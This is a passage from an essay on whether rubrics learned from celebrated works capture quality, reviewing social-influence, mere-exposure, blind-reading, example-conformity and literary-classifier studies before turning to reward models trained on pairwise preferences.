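Quality still mattered in Music Lab, presumably because real listeners don't only copy. But the experiment suggests that a rubric shouldn't try to explain every difference in fame. Salganik and colleagues point out that the more people know about each other's choices, the more they will seem to agree, so that the characteristics of success "will seem predictable in retrospect". Critics in different social worlds could have made different lists of what the top songs had in common, each with equal confidence.

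Small differences in fame among the most famous works are probably the least informative about quality. When the researchers measured success by share of downloads, the best songs were the hardest to predict, because a good song could be either a modest success or a huge one. Tim O'Brien's story appears in ten anthologies and Shirley Jackson's in five, but that difference is weak evidence that O'Brien's is better.

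### Reversing the ranking

*Leading the Herd astray* (2008) reports an experiment with 12,207 participants that inverted songs' true popularity, presenting the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking came true over time, at least in part, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. The inversion also weakened the correlation between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

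Downloads dropped, apparently because many people tried the supposedly popular songs and didn't want them. If people simply liked whatever seemed popular, it shouldn't have mattered which songs were at the top.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests how a better option might recover from a bad start. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but others choose what they think is best, which gives later people a reason to choose it too. Suppose 40% of listeners download whichever of two songs is ahead and the rest judge for themselves. If 90% of those who judge for themselves prefer the song that is behind, that song gets 54% of new downloads and eventually takes the lead. If only 70% prefer it, it gets 42% and never catches up. So a work can overcome a bad start if it is obviously better, but may stay obscure forever if it is only somewhat better.

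This fits both experiments. It is another reason to draw a rubric's contrast set from ordinary works, since the difference between a celebrated work and a nearly celebrated one may be mostly luck.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they measure quality by popularity among people who can't see what others chose. Salganik and colleagues say that this measure includes the participants' existing preferences. If most participants liked a certain guitar sound because they had grown up with it, songs with that sound would count as better. The experiments can separate a song's appeal from the effect of other people's choices, but they can't show whether an appealing song is good.

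Results also might not carry over from songs on a website to stories in anthologies. Salganik and Watts did find similar results when they repeated the experiment with 2,930 people whose demographics and musical preferences were quite different. The original researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have marketing, critics and media attention. But an anthology editor probably reads more carefully than a visitor to a music website listens. It is hard to say which matters more.

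### Liking what one has seen before

Download counts can make a song popular by getting more people to listen to it, which wouldn't by itself change what anyone thinks of the song. But there is evidence that repeated contact with a work makes people like it more, even when they don't remember the contact. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. If it is strong, readers asked to judge a rubric's examples may approve of them partly because they have seen them so often.

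In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, tested the idea on Impressionist paintings. He had viewers compare pairs of works by the same artist, with similar dates, subjects and colours, so that little besides familiarity would differ. To estimate familiarity, he and an assistant spent 20 months searching Cornell's libraries for reproductions of 132 works. They found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. Some works appeared twice, while Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times.

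Cutting then showed 66 pairs to 166 undergraduates for about eight seconds each. They preferred the more often reproduced work 59% of the time, and the preference was stronger when the gap in reproductions was larger (a correlation of 0.54). Cutting measured the gap using the logarithm of the counts, so going from 10 reproductions to 20 counts about as much as going from 100 to 200. The students said they recognized only 2.7% of the works, and how often they recognized a work did not predict whether they preferred it.

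Another explanation for these figures is that publishers reproduce the better paintings and students can tell which ones are better. One of Cutting's two answers was to show some of the pairs to children aged 6 to 9, who had seen little Impressionist art. They chose the more reproduced work only 51% of the time. This suggests that exposure influenced the students, but children may just be worse at noticing quality, and these children seemed to like bright colours.

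The other answer, a classroom experiment, is better evidence. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophy paper that defends Cutting's findings, describes how he showed students paintings for about two seconds each at the start of 21 class meetings. They saw the less reproduced work of each pair four times during the term and the more reproduced one once. At the end, they preferred the more reproduced work 48% of the time. If the earlier preference had been entirely a response to quality, a few extra seconds with the less reproduced painting shouldn't have removed it.

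The effect is real but not large. A preference of 59% means that students chose the less familiar painting about four times out of ten, and the classroom exposure evened out preferences without producing a clear preference for the obscure works. All the paintings were by major artists, so exposure may well determine which of two good Renoirs people prefer without being able to make them prefer a bad painting to a good one.

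### Looking again at Thomas Kinkade

In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues describe an experiment on how exposure affects people's responses to bad art. Students were repeatedly shown landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom critics despise, and by John Everett Millais, a respected English Pre-Raphaelite. They came to like Kinkade's paintings less, but not Millais's. The researchers concluded that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. On this view, looking at a painting repeatedly helps people see how good or bad it is.

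If that were right, it would support the canon's claim to quality, because teachers and readers return to canonical works more than to any others, and a bad work should lose admirers as they return to it. The University of Leeds' announcement of the findings, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, quotes Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, as saying that the results suggest quality "remains in the picture".

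The numbers are less convincing. According to *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, the students rated their liking on a 10-point scale, and their average ratings were as follows:

| Painter | Students who saw each painting once | Students who saw paintings repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

The rise for Millais was not statistically significant. More importantly, the researchers did not find a significant interaction, so they could not show that exposure affected the two painters differently, which was the point of the experiment. They relied on their own opinion in treating Kinkade's paintings as the bad ones, but students who saw each painting only once liked Kinkade's significantly more than Millais's.

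Repeated viewing may have corrected the students' first impressions, since the ratings swapped places after several viewings and the students then agreed with the critics. But people can also get tired of a picture, and bright, sugary pictures might be especially tiring whether or not they are bad.

The researchers then proposed repeated viewing as a rough test of quality, since people should come to dislike bad art and like other art more. While looking for bad paintings for a follow-up, they considered the artist Armen Eloyan, whose work critics had described as flagrantly tasteless. After a while they came to like the paintings, so they dropped Eloyan from the list. This is a worrying way to apply the test, because dropping every supposedly bad artist whose work improves with exposure would leave only artists who support the theory.

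Cutting objected that nobody can generalize from one bad artist to all bad art. He argued that an adequate experiment would need at least two good and two bad artists from the same period, and would have to show the same pattern for both good artists and the same pattern for both bad ones. He readily accepted, though, that exposure might work differently for good and bad art, and noted that overexposure is well known.

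He also denies that his results make quality irrelevant. He distinguishes between how a canon forms and how it lasts, and he names six causes of the Impressionist canon: early purchases by collectors, bequests to museums, publicity, curators' decisions about what to keep on display, later attention from art historians, and mere exposure. He says mere exposure helps maintain the canon but is not the dominant cause. He left quality out of the account only because he had no idea how to measure it.

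*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* draws a more sceptical conclusion. If people can like a painting for reasons they are unaware of, they can't be confident that they are responding to its merits, and a work's long survival is poor evidence of its value. The paper limits this to fine distinctions, such as whether one film is a masterpiece and another merely good, and accepts that people can tell a trained artist's still life from a beginner's. This limited conclusion seems about right for Music Lab too, but the paper overstates the case when it says that reaching the top of the charts was not correlated with quality. Salganik and colleagues found a positive relationship on average.

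### One painting or a whole style

The philosopher Bence Nanay made a different objection, which matters more for rubrics than for the debate about canons. Cutting showed that seeing a particular painting makes people like it, but not that seeing many Monets makes people like Impressionism or an unfamiliar Monet. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* replies that this hardly matters, because the canon consists of particular works, and people can flock to the *Mona Lisa* without having an opinion about other sixteenth-century portraits.

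That is a fair reply about the *Mona Lisa*, but a learned rubric scores new works that nobody has seen before. If exposure only increases liking for the particular works people have seen, it can put the wrong exemplars on the list, but it gives readers no reason to prefer a new story that resembles them. Exposure would make readers favor the exemplars' style only if the liking it produces spread to similar works.

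There is some evidence that repeated exposure to something also slightly increases people's liking for similar things. Cutting cites an experiment by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc in which people who had repeatedly seen certain Chinese characters or polygons came to like them more. They also came to like unseen characters or polygons of the same kind, but the effect was smaller, and liking a polygon is very different from judging a story.

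Cutting's own data suggest otherwise. He asked 21 students to rate how typical each work was of Impressionist painting, and their ratings were unrelated to which works other viewers had preferred or how often books reproduced them. So people liked the familiar paintings more but didn't particularly like the ones that looked most Impressionist. There were few raters, and all the paintings were more or less Impressionist, so the result can't rule out a preference for the style over other styles.

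It would be easy enough to test directly whether exposure to a style makes people prefer new works in that style. Cutting liked the idea of showing people many landscapes by Sisley and then checking whether they had come to prefer his other landscapes, perhaps to Pissarro's. For fiction, one group could read a dozen minimalist stories and another a dozen ornate ones, and both could then rate the same new stories. Until someone does this, exposure is a good reason to distrust readers' opinions of famous works, but a much weaker reason to distrust their opinions of new works in a famous style.

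### Novels without their covers

Readers can be influenced by what they know about a work even if they have never seen it. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* describes a study by Frédéric Brochet in which tasters received the same wine under two labels. Those who thought it was a great wine described it as complex and balanced, while those who thought it was a table wine found it simple, unbalanced and faulty. If a famous name influences readers of a novel in the same way, their ratings will partly reflect the name.

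The best way to find out whether knowing the author changes readers' ratings would be to give two groups the same passages and tell only one group who wrote them. *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (van Cranenburgh and Koolen, 2020) instead compares blind ratings of passages with ratings that other people had given to the same novels by title. The ratings by title come from a Dutch survey in which about 14,000 people rated how literary they found novels they had read from a list of 401. For the blind test, 48 readers used the same seven-point scale to rate 250-word passages from eight of these novels, with authors and titles removed and the main characters' names reduced to initials.

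They chose four novels that the survey had rated as highly literary and four from the middle of the scale. They left out the least literary novels, since the genre of those is too easy to recognize. The results were:

| Novel | Genre | Average blind rating | Rank in the survey, out of 401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortier, *Godenslaap* | Literary | 5.8 | 2 |
| Durlacher, *De Held* | Literary | 4.9 | 56 |
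| Dijkzeul, *Gouden Bergen* | Suspense | 4.7 | 156 |
| Den Tex, *Wachtwoord* | Suspense | 4.6 | 147 |
| Smit, *Vloed* | Literary | 4.3 | 103 |
| Van der Heijden, *Tonio* | Literary | 4.3 | 7 |
| Dorrestein, *De stiefmoeder* | Literary | 4.0 | 64 |
| Appel, *Van twee kanten* | Suspense | 3.4 | 184 |

The blind readers agreed with the survey about the top and bottom novels but not about much in between. *Tonio*, which ranked seventh in the survey, came sixth of the eight novels in the blind reading, behind two thrillers. The rank correlation between the two orderings is about 0.45, but with only eight novels, the true correlation could be anything from weakly negative to very strongly positive. Somewhat more reassuringly, most individual readers had a correlation above 0.4 with the survey.

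Part of the disagreement may come from reputation. In the survey, people gave some thrillers low ratings, with comments like "It's a suspense novel", and they rated literary novels by women half a point lower on average than those by men. Both gaps shrank when readers couldn't see what they were reading. But Dijkzeul and Den Tex have both earned recognition from the main Dutch prize for suspense novels, so their prose may be better than the genre's reputation suggests.

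The passages were also only 250 words long. One reviewer called the plot of *Gouden Bergen* predictable, which would hurt the book's rating in the survey but could not affect readers who saw only a passage. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen compare the task to judging a wine from a single drop. They recruited the readers from their own social network, picked the passages arbitrarily, and present the study as a pilot.

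Another problem with taking the agreement as evidence of quality is that the researchers asked how literary a passage was without defining the word, and 250 words show little except style. Readers mostly explained high ratings by pointing to elaborate and sophisticated language, and several rated the Den Tex passage low because it mentioned football. These readers seem to have known what a prestigious novel sounds like. A program trained on the survey's ratings was even better at recognizing that style, since its predictions for most of the eight novels were closer to the survey than the blind readers' ratings were. The experiment therefore shows that prestige goes with a recognizable style, but it doesn't show whether that style is good.

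The readers' comments also show why such judgements are hard to turn into criteria. In the passage by Dorrestein, a woman watching some children thinks of herself as "Mrs Pacman". Many readers picked out the phrase. One gave the passage 6 out of 7 for being surprising, and another gave it 1 for mixing old-fashioned words with modern imagery. A criterion such as "contains striking images" would count the phrase as a virtue, even though the second reader considered it a flaw.

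### Copying features from examples

So far the question has been whether people can judge celebrated works fairly, but a rubric and the exemplars behind it also affect people who make new things. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) tested what happens when people see a few examples just before they try to invent something.

In the first of three experiments, 94 students had 20 minutes to sketch as many new toys as they could, and another 20 minutes to invent creatures for an imaginary planet. Before each task, some of them spent 90 seconds looking at three examples, while the others saw none. The example toys all had a ball, involved a lot of physical activity and used electronics, and the example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail.

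Students in both groups produced about three ideas per task, but those who had seen examples borrowed features from them. Balls appeared in 31% of their toys, compared with 11% in the other group, and tails appeared in 37% of their creatures, compared with 15%. Averaged over the three features, the share rose from 22% to 35% for toys and from 11% to 24% for creatures. The researchers call this a conformity effect. In their next experiment, with 91 students, a 23-minute delay between the examples and the task did not significantly weaken the effect.

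Perhaps the students thought they were supposed to imitate the examples. To check this, the researchers gave 80 more students the creature task under four sets of instructions:

| Condition | Average share of creatures with each example feature |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples, no special instruction | 25% |
| Examples, told to be as different as possible | 33% |
| Examples, told to make similar creatures | 44% |

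Students who were told to be different, and warned that examples like these restrict people's creativity, still used the features significantly more than students who had seen no examples. Each group had only 20 students, so the apparent increase from 25% to 33% is probably noise, and the rise from 16% to 25% was only marginally significant. But there is no sign that people can stop borrowing just because someone tells them to. A writing teacher who hands out "Cathedral" and asks for something completely unlike it may still get stories that borrow from it.

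People copy faults as well. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jansson and Smith, in which engineering students and professional designers worked on products such as a measuring cup for blind people. Those who had seen an example reproduced even its unsuitable features. When the example lacked something important, such as a way to handle overflow, their designs tended to lack it too. Kant described something similar in pupils who copy a master's blemishes, but these designers had only just seen the example and had no reverence for it.

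None of this shows that the copied work was worse. Smith and colleagues counted features and did not ask anyone to judge the toys or creatures. They assumed that ideas sharing features with an example are less novel, which seems almost true by definition.

It turned out to be wrong, at least for toys. In *Constraining or Constructive?*, George, Wiley and colleagues (2019) repeated the toy task in two experiments and had people rate how novel the toys were. Participants who saw examples again tended to use the examples' features, but raters judged their toys more novel than those of participants who had seen none. The same thing happened when the instructions told participants to be different from the examples.

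The likely explanation is that people without examples start from toys they remember, most of which are ordinary. One of the original example toys had two players pedal bikes to build up electromagnetic fields that pushed a metal ball toward the opponent. Someone who borrows the ball and the electronics from that toy may well design something less like the toys in shops than someone who starts with a doll. If so, the effect of an example depends on what the person would have done without it. Studying "Girl" might make a beginner's stories less conventional even if the beginner copies its form, while a writer who already had an unusual idea could lose it.

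These ratings measure novelty rather than quality, so they don't show that the toys were more fun. Raters who score toys one at a time may also not notice that many people have borrowed the same unusual feature. Each toy could be more novel than average while the whole set became more alike.

### A rubric, exemplars, or both

Lipnevich, McCallen and colleagues (2013), in *Mind the gap!*, compared rubrics with exemplars directly. The participants were 100 second-year students at three campuses who had to write a research proposal of two to three pages for a course on child development. After they had handed in a first draft, the researchers randomly gave each of them a detailed rubric, three exemplars, or both, and asked them to revise. The rubric had ten criteria with three levels each. The exemplars were a weak, an average and an excellent proposal. The average scores, out of 30, were:

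| Material | Students | First draft | Second draft | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 36 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 5.7 |
| Exemplars | 32 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 3.9 |
| Both | 32 | 18.7 | 22.3 | 3.6 |

All three groups improved a lot, and the students with only the rubric did significantly better than the others. The university's ethics board did not allow a group without any material, so part of the gain could come just from making a second attempt. The researchers think this unlikely, because students in an earlier study who revised an essay without feedback hardly improved.

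Oddly, adding exemplars to a rubric made it less useful. In discussions afterwards, students said they had barely looked at the weak and average proposals and had modelled their own on the excellent one. "It was really easy to make my proposal look like the one you provided," one told the instructor. Students given both the rubric and the exemplars also relied mostly on the excellent proposal. Lipnevich and colleagues suggest that students with only the rubric had to examine their own work, whereas those with an exemplar could imitate it without checking whether they understood the task.

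A less flattering explanation is that the rubric group scored higher because they knew exactly what would earn points, since the researchers graded the proposals with the same rubric they had given the students. The researchers reply that students given both the rubric and the exemplar should then have done equally well. But most of that group said they paid more attention to the exemplar than to the rubric, so their lower scores are what one would expect if the rubric mainly helped people who used it to collect points. A second set of graders who had never seen the rubric could have settled this by comparing the drafts, much as judges without the rubric did for the medical training run.

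The gain in the exemplar group is evidence that imitation can improve a piece of work, since students who openly copied the excellent proposal raised their scores by nearly four points. But the researchers had written the exemplars to match the levels of the rubric, so these students were indirectly copying the grading criteria. A research proposal must also contain certain parts, such as a description of the participants and the procedure, and an exemplar can usefully show students which of these their drafts are missing. Short stories have few required parts, so copying an excellent one would probably help a weak writer less.

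## Corpus studies of what sets prestigious writing apart

Students in these experiments copied from a handful of examples. Literary scholars can compare hundreds or thousands of celebrated books with ordinary ones, usually by training a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into groups.

A classifier is a learned rubric in its plainest form. Researchers supply the exemplars and the contrast set and decide what to count, such as how often each word appears. The program then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. In a common version, the probability that a book with word frequencies $x_j$ is one of the celebrated ones is

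$$P(\text{celebrated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on word $j$ and $b$ is a constant. The sum is a rubric score, and the rest of the formula turns it into a probability. If there are more words than books, the program can nearly always sort its training books perfectly by memorizing their quirks, so what matters is how well it sorts books by authors it has never seen.

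### A rubric with 3,200 criteria

Underwood and Sellers (2016), in *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, applied this method to English-language poetry from 1820 to 1919. Their exemplars were 360 volumes drawn mostly from reviews in 14 selective periodicals, such as the *Atlantic* and the *Edinburgh Review*. They counted hostile and friendly reviews equally, because they took being reviewed at all as a sign of distinction. For contrast, they chose 360 volumes at random from HathiTrust, a digital library that pools the collections of large libraries, and excluded any poet already among the exemplars.

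The program classified books by the frequencies of the 3,200 most common words. For each of the 636 authors, the researchers trained it on everyone else's books and then had it classify that author's. It was right 77.5% of the time, or 79.2% after an adjustment for publication date. Graduate students and professors who study the period were right 64% of the time, though they saw single pages and the program was given whole books.

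These figures apply to an even mixture of the two groups. Suppose periodicals reviewed only 1% of all poetry volumes, and the program classified 79.2% of each group correctly. Periodicals would have reviewed 3.7% of the volumes it picked out, which is better than choosing at random but too low for an editor to rely on.

Concrete language and a dark tone raised a volume's score. "Shuddering", "blind", "hollow" and "blank" were among the words that raised it most. "Low", "hate" and "bitter" also raised it, while "high", "love" and "sweet" lowered it. Uplifting religious and political verse full of "we" and "our" scored lowest, such as George Loomis's poem for Decoration Day about "precious blood on Freedom's altar shed".

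The preference for concrete language resembles the "particular detail" criterion from the ten anthologized stories, and concrete language could plausibly be a virtue in any century. The word "blank" seems less likely to improve a poem. Underwood and Sellers suggest that reviewers may have been reacting against sentimentality, in which case a word like "blank" mainly showed that a poet was not sentimental.

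The program can't have been measuring quality directly, because it ignored word order. A volume with its words rearranged alphabetically would get the same score. Underwood and Sellers acknowledge this. They admire the last line of Christina Rossetti's "Echo", which hardly affects her score, and they compare the program to a literary agent who gives broad advice about what gets reviewed.

The contrast set also affected what the program learned. HathiTrust draws mainly on American libraries, so it holds more obscure American poets than obscure British ones. The program correctly classified 83.5% of American and Canadian volumes but 74.7% of British and Irish ones, and some of its success probably came from recognizing nationality. Gender did not cause a similar problem, since women wrote about a quarter of the volumes in each group and the main patterns held when the researchers used only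 women's books.

### A century of rising scores

Models trained on a single quarter-century correctly classified 76.8% of the whole collection on average. Underwood and Sellers had expected to need a separate model for every twenty years because they thought poetic standards would change faster. The same list of words separated Byron from his obscure contemporaries in 1821 and T. S. Eliot from his in 1917. Accuracy was much lower only for the years before 1840, at 66.7%.

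This is some evidence against Kant's view that no formula can anticipate what later readers will admire. But the program predicted only which poets reviewers would consider worth discussing, and avoiding sentimental abstractions might belong to what Kant called the mechanical part of art.

Scores also rose over time for both reviewed and obscure volumes. A model trained on poetry from 1845 to 1869 gave higher scores to volumes from the 1870s than to its training volumes. New poetry tended to slightly exaggerate the features that had recently marked prestige, so later poets had to be darker and more concrete to stand out.

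Poets may have copied prominent poets, and reviewers may have rewarded the resemblance. Or poets and reviewers may both have believed that concrete, unsentimental language was better, and poets kept moving further in that direction. Underwood and Sellers suggest that critics and authors may imitate and exaggerate the standards implicit in prominent examples. They also consider the reverse, that taste was already drifting and readers in each decade admired whatever least resembled the older writing they found embarrassing.

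Famous and obscure poets did not become harder to tell apart over time, so the obscure poets were not simply catching up; the famous ones were changing too. Accuracy was 77.3% for volumes from before 1876 and 80.5% for later ones, although the growing share of Americans may explain the increase. Scores also followed poets' birth dates more closely than publication dates, which suggests that poets formed their style early and did not keep adjusting it to recent reviews. Either learning a standard in youth or imitating admired books early on could explain this.

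In *Patterns of Canon* (2025), Brottrager, Barré and colleagues examined whether later fiction resembles the canon. They linked each of about 5,000 Danish, English, French and German texts to the three earlier texts it most resembled on five simple measures, including sentence length and variety of vocabulary. If authors generally wrote like the canon, canonical works should have attracted the most links.

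Four measures of how central a text was in the network correlated only weakly with its canonical status, at 0.14 to 0.17 in English and about 0.07 in French. The German correlations were too small to be statistically significant, and the Danish ones were close to zero or slightly negative. Some groups of similar texts did have canonical works at their centre, such as one around Dickens's Christmas stories. In two French groups, though, popular serials like Eugène Sue's *Les Mystères de Paris* were at the centre and the canonized novels were at the edges.

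These results make it unlikely that works become canonical mainly by resembling many others, although five crude measures could easily fail to detect imitation that a critic would notice. For the poetry, a shared direction seems a better explanation than close copying, but that direction could still be a fashion.

### What Dutch readers call literary

Being reviewed is a yes-or-no matter, but readers can also say how literary a book is. Van Cranenburgh and Bod (2017), in *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language*, used the Dutch survey that later supplied the novels for the blind test of short passages. They trained a program on a thousand sentences from each of 369 novels and had it predict the average rating of novels by authors it had not seen. They measured success by the share of variation explained:

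$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a novel's actual rating, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average rating of all the novels. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, or 100%. The researchers added information step by step:

| Information available to the program | Variation explained |
|---|---|
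| Average sentence length | 16.4% |
| Adding dialogue, common words, repetitiveness and clichés | 30.0% |
| Adding topics | 52.2% |
| Adding word pairs, letter sequences and sentence structure | 61.2% |
| Adding the publisher's genre label | 74.3% |
| Adding the author's gender and whether the book is a translation | 76.0% |

The text alone therefore explained about 61% of the variation. The typical error was still 62% as large as the error from guessing the average for every novel (0.62 is roughly the square root of the unexplained share, 0.39).

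Van Cranenburgh and Bod conclude that literary judgements are not arbitrary and depend to a large extent on the text itself. The survey's participants saw each book's author and title, but the researchers argue that this doesn't affect their results because the program was given neither. Withholding them isn't quite enough, because if readers mark thrillers down for being thrillers, a program that can recognize a thriller from its words will learn to do the same. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen later warned that such models may pick up effects of genre and gender as well as literariness.

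Genre seems to matter a lot. The genre label alone explains 58.3% of the variation, almost as much as the entire text. Together they explain 74.3%, and either one could account for about 45 of those percentage points. The text adds 16 points beyond the label, which shows that the program learned more than genre. Of all the kinds of textual information, topics added the most. Topics are groups of words that tend to occur together, and they mostly reflect what a book is about.

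Of the ten novels with the largest errors, nine were highly literary novels that the program underrated. It rated Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending* and Jonathan Franzen's *Freedom* more than two points too low on the seven-point scale. The error for J. J. Voskuil's *Buurman* was about as large, and Haruki Murakami's *1Q84* was rated nearly two points too low. The average sentence length in these four novels ranged from 8 to 16 words, compared with 18 to 25 in four literary novels that the program predicted well, such as Umberto Eco's *The Prague Cemetery*.

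Van Cranenburgh and Bod suggest that a simple, well-made sentence may carry no obvious marks of literary style. Readers still recognized these novels as literary, perhaps from their plots and characters or from the names on their covers. Either way, the program had learned a style that many prestigious novels share, and it underrated books that earned prestige in some other way. If the readers were right about them, these books are the "atypical and good" works that are most needed to test a learned rubric.

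### Different kinds of success

Dutch readers associated literature with long sentences, while the ten anthologized American stories suggested plain prose as a criterion. Someone who learned a rubric from the books those readers considered literary might mark down the American stories, and vice versa.

Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Good Books are Complex Matters*, compared several kinds of success within one collection of 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. Their canonical group combined Penguin Classics with novels by authors who appear in the Norton anthologies or often on English literature syllabuses. They trained a classifier to tell each group from a sample of other novels of the same size, so guessing would be right half the time:

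| Group | Novels | Accuracy | Typical language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 618 | 75% | Least predictable, hard to read |
| By Nobel laureates | 85 | 76% | Unpredictable, hard to read |
| Longlisted for a Pulitzer or National Book Award | 144 | 65% | Unpredictable, hard to read |
| Bestsellers | 228 | 68% | Predictable, easy to read |
| Rated above 3.8 on Goodreads | 4,680 | 64% | Predictable |

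The canonical novels had the highest perplexity, meaning they were the hardest to predict. Bestsellers and novels rated highly on Goodreads, where readers rate books out of five, had below-average perplexity. The paper puts the Nobel group second in one passage and the prize-listed novels second in another. *Perplexing Canon* (Wu, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) also found that canonical novels were harder to predict, which it attributed largely to a more varied vocabulary and a noun-heavy style.

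The measurement depends on which language model is used. Bizzoni and colleagues used versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is very weak by current standards. A famous novel may appear so often in a stronger model's training data that the model can predict the text from memory. *Understanding Literary Texts by LLMs* (2024), a study of Chinese poetry, found that poems from a school known for unusual expressions had high perplexity, but those by the famous poets Du Fu and Li Shangyin had remarkably low perplexity, probably because they were in the model's training data. Low perplexity can therefore mean that a text is conventional or that it is famous. Memorization would help much less in predicting new writing in a canonical style.

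If the GPT-2 result holds for newer models, a rubric learned from canonical novels would tend to favour less predictable writing, so it might offset any bias toward predictable text in the LLM judge that applies it. A rubric learned from bestsellers or Goodreads ratings would tend to reinforce that bias. Controlled tests can determine whether LLM judges actually have it.

Another problem with average ratings is that a rubric fitted to them will favour books that few people dislike. Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp (2025) found that complex, canon-like novels divide Goodreads readers, while mainstream novels get more uniform ratings. Suppose half of a novel's readers give it five stars and half give it two, while everyone gives another novel four. The second novel has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.5, although nobody gave it five stars.

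The results also depend on how prestige is defined. Underwood (2017) reports in *Finding the great divide* that, for fiction from 1850 to 1949, a classifier told books reviewed in elite magazines from random ones about 72.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83% when the reviewed books came only from the small literary magazines, excluding the *New Yorker* and the *New Republic*. The narrower group had a more distinct style, so a rubric based on it would reward that style more strongly.

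*Comparative Computational Analysis of Global Structure in Canonical, Non-Canonical and Non-Literary Texts* (Mohseni, Gast and Redies, 2020) used the critic Harold Bloom's list of the Western canon. It found that canonical works differed from others mainly in variability, such as how much sentence length changes over the course of a book. A rubric that rewarded either long or short sentences would miss this difference. The researchers say that a different canon, such as one of African American literature, might give different results.

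Still, the rubrics need not all conflict. Underwood and Sellers suspect most measures of literary distinction would broadly agree, and the canonical, Nobel and prize-listed novels do share an unpredictable, demanding style. The sharper difference seems to be between books that experts admire and books that sell.

### Popularity against prestige

Porter's *Popularity/Prestige* (2018), a Stanford Literary Lab pamphlet, treats popularity and prestige as separate dimensions. It maps 1,406 authors, measuring popularity by their number of Goodreads ratings and prestige by the number of scholarly articles about them in a large bibliography. Shakespeare and Dickens are high on both. Stephen King is far ahead of most authors in popularity, while scholars study the medieval poet John Gower but he has few readers.

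Treating the canon as a single group can therefore produce strange comparisons. Porter's example is a canon that includes the science fiction writer Ursula K. Le Guin and the Renaissance poet Philip Sidney but excludes Joe Haldeman, another science fiction writer, who had over 170,000 Goodreads ratings but fewer than 30 articles. Le Guin's books surely have more in common with Haldeman's than with Sidney's, yet a classifier would have to look for features that Le Guin and Sidney share and Haldeman lacks. It might find some, but they would be poor guidance for a science fiction writer.

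Underwood also estimates that popularity and prestige went together fairly closely in the mid-nineteenth century but much less by 1925. A classifier trained on Victorian fiction may therefore partly learn what separates books that sold from books that didn't, even if its exemplars come from elite reviews. According to Porter, most of the British novelists now considered canonical, such as Dickens, were widely read in their own century, whereas few Americans had read Melville or Dickinson before twentieth-century critics promoted them. A rubric learned from the British group would reflect more of the general public's taste.

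The same text can also change groups. Before 1970, the bibliography listed only four articles about Zora Neale Hurston, whose novels were all out of print. After Alice Walker and others championed her work, the total passed 700, and by 2018 she had more Goodreads ratings than Milton. Stephen McKenna's novel *Sonia* was among the ten bestselling books in the United States in 1918, but a century later he had 45 Goodreads ratings and one article.

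A classifier trained in 1969 could easily have had Hurston's novels in its contrast set, while one trained today would have them among its prestigious examples. The two would learn different weights from the same novels. Such a classifier predicts reception, and high accuracy cannot show whether that reception came from quality or from visibility.

These studies also don't test what happens when someone writes to get a high score. Joining the short sentences of *The Sense of an Ending* with commas would probably raise its predicted rating, but nobody would think it a better novel. The books in these studies were all finished before the programs existed, so their writers could not have tried this. The nineteenth-century poets came closest, since their work moved toward the features that the program rewarded and the program could still tell the two groups apart, but they had no list of weights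 to work from.

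## Reward models trained on acclaimed or popular work

The classifiers in these studies learn from books that researchers have sorted into celebrated and ordinary. Reward models usually learn from pairs of works in which one is labeled as better. The labels may come from votes, citations or an expert's edits, and what the model learns depends on the source.

### Learning from pairs

The usual method, called the Bradley-Terry model, uses the formula for recorded choices given earlier. Training minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

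$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the two works have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen work scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Suppose a very simple reward model scores stories on two features, exact detail and brevity, and both weights start at zero. With a step size of 1, each pair changes the weight on feature $j$ by

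$$\Delta w_j = (1 - P)\,(x_{j,\text{chosen}} - x_{j,\text{rejected}})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the right choice and $x_j$ is the amount of the feature in each story. In the first pair, the winner is one unit more detailed and one unit briefer than the loser. $P$ is 0.5, so both weights rise to 0.5. The program can't tell whether detail or brevity won. In the second pair, the winner is one unit more detailed but one unit longer. The two stories now have equal scores, so $P$ is 0.5 again, and the weight on detail rises to 1 while the weight on brevity drops back to 0.

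The program can separate two features only if they vary independently in some pairs. A feature that is the same in both works gets no weight, because the difference is zero. Real reward models are neural networks without named features, but developers who don't want a model to learn that some topics are more popular than others can still pair stories on the same topic.

Developers test the model by counting how often it scores the winner higher in pairs kept out of training. This test alone can't show whether the model has learned quality because, as with the four groups of stories earlier, a model that measures only style will do well if the better works are usually also the more typical ones. It helps to know what the two works in each pair had in common, and whether the model still does well on pairs built in a different way.

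### Votes on Reddit

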